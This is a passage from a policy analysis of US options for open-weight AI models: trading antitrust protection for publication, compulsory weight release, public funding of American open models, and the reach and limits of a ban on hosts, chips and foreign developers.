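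A suitable release would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the developer's intellectual property. The institute thinks such releases are possible but calls the range narrow. The capability lag suggests how little time a company would have. If Chinese open models are four months behind the closed frontier, an American company would have to publish a model less than four months after launching it as a paid service, before customers could download something better. The independent evaluation would have to fit into those months, and the company would lose much of the time it now has to earn back the cost of training.

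The exchange could also distort the safety test. If a developer keeps its antitrust protection when its model fails, a developer that would rather not publish has a reason to submit a model that will fail. If it loses the protection, it has a reason to look for a lenient evaluator. Congress could reduce both problems by having someone else choose the evaluator and by requiring the developer to publish a less capable model in place of one that fails.

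### Compulsory publication

Gold's much simpler proposal would require any company that offers a model to the public to publish its weights. Anthropic would have had to release Fable's weights on the day the service opened. Companies could keep internal and research models to themselves, though governments could still get access.

Gold prefers this to embedded evaluators or computing thresholds because he expects every complicated rule to end in regulatory capture. He argues that only the frontier companies understand the technical details well enough to help write such rules, and that each incident leads to a new requirement that nobody later removes. He thinks his rule leaves the companies nothing "to game or dodge".

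But companies could avoid the law by changing whom they sell to. Anthropic initially gave Mythos 5 only to a few trusted partners, so the law might not have applied to it. If companies had to publish weights in order to sell to everyone, more of them would probably sell their best models under private contracts to large customers or use them only internally. Small businesses would lose access, and the most powerful models would stay inside the companies, which is what Zuckerberg fears most.

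The proposal also includes no safety test. A company can now sell a model with dangerous capabilities behind imperfect filters. Under Gold's law, it would have to publish the model without those filters or take it off the market. Gold might welcome a withdrawal, since he wants to slow the companies down, but the law would let the company choose.

Companies would probably demand compensation as well. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution. It also found that the government owed nothing for disclosing data that a company had submitted to get permission to sell its product, if the company knew in advance that the data might be disclosed. A law that applied only to future models would therefore have a better chance in court than one that covered Fable.

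### Public money for American open models

The congressional report of November recommends a national open-weight programme, and the July letter that Microsoft published also asked for public investment.

Subsidies would fund training, for which competition among hosts leaves little money. The government could also attach conditions to them, which would give it some influence over safety without a new licensing law. For example, it might pay only for models whose developers meet RAND's proposed evaluation criteria, which almost none of the models in RAND's review met in full.

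Congress would have to keep funding the programme for as long as it wanted American models to be among the best. As a hypothetical example, if a competitive model cost $500 million to train and stayed competitive for six months, successful training runs alone would cost $1 billion a year.

The programme is meant to produce open models better than the Chinese ones, but a model that is better at everything would also give attackers capabilities they could not download before. The argument that a release adds little risk because an equivalent is already available works only for a model that is no better than its rivals. A programme could avoid some of the danger by using filtering or modular training to leave out sensitive material, if those methods work at that scale.

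### What a ban could reach

Proposals for an American ban have mostly concerned Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the White House could impose sanctions on their developers, and the Commerce Department considered putting several on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask whether anyone could implement a ban on open weights at all. A government could enforce some parts far more easily than others:

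| Target | What an American ban could do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded copies | Penalise companies that keep using them | Private copies and disguised versions |
| Foreign developers | Cut them off from American customers and suppliers | Anything they publish from abroad |
| Hosts | Remove models from American download sites and clouds | Foreign hosts and direct file sharing |
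| Chips | Make training and large-scale use harder | Existing models that run on few chips |

Sharma (2026) recounts in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and released the weights on 27 July. A ban the next day would have been too late to remove every copy. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. American export rules also generally exclude published software and technology.

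Modified copies of a banned model would be hard to define and to find. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban would treat an American startup's improved version of a Chinese model, or a derivative hosted in Europe. Cursor, an American startup, has already built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. Inspectors could identify an exact copy by its hash, but even slight fine-tuning would change the hash.

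Foreign developers can ignore an American ban and may benefit from it. Lawfare reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which it marketed as a model without borders, the day after the order that took Fable 5 offline. The Entity List would be a poor way to stop Americans from using such a model, because it mainly restricts what they may send to a listed company, not what they may download from one.

Sanctions could stop payments to Moonshot, but free downloads of its models might be protected. The main US sanctions law doesn't let the president block the import of "informational materials", and a federal judge relied partly on that exception in 2020 when he halted restrictions on TikTok. Courts haven't tested whether the exception covers model weights. Congress could avoid the question by passing a new law.

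Hosts are much easier for the law to reach. A Tech Policy Press article disputes the claim that a ban would affect only law-abiding users. It argues that people who want an outlawed model still need somewhere to download it and computers to run it on, and that American law can reach companies that provide these, such as Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It adds that governments ban other things that criminals can still find, and that making them harder to get has some value.

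The size of the model determines how much that value is. If each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes four bits, the weights alone need 1.4 terabytes of memory:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

The model's weights would fill at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few criminals own such a system, so closing American clouds to the model would force many of them to rent one abroad. But a model with 20 billion parameters needs only about 10 gigabytes at the same precision and fits on a good laptop. Controls on hosts and chips would therefore work best against the largest models, and would become less effective as smaller models improve.

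Much of the burden of restricting open-weight models would fall on legitimate users. The Atlantic Council cites a Y Combinator survey in which nearly half of responding startup founders used such models in their products. Just Security argues that export controls on American open models would force developers to check who was downloading the weights, which would end open access while doing little about misuse in the United States.

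The Atlantic Council would rather "regulate conduct, not code". The June executive order partly does this by directing the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecution leaves researchers and businesses free to use open weights, and it can deter criminals who expect to be caught. It protects less against attackers in countries that won't extradite them, or against someone willing to die in a biological attack.
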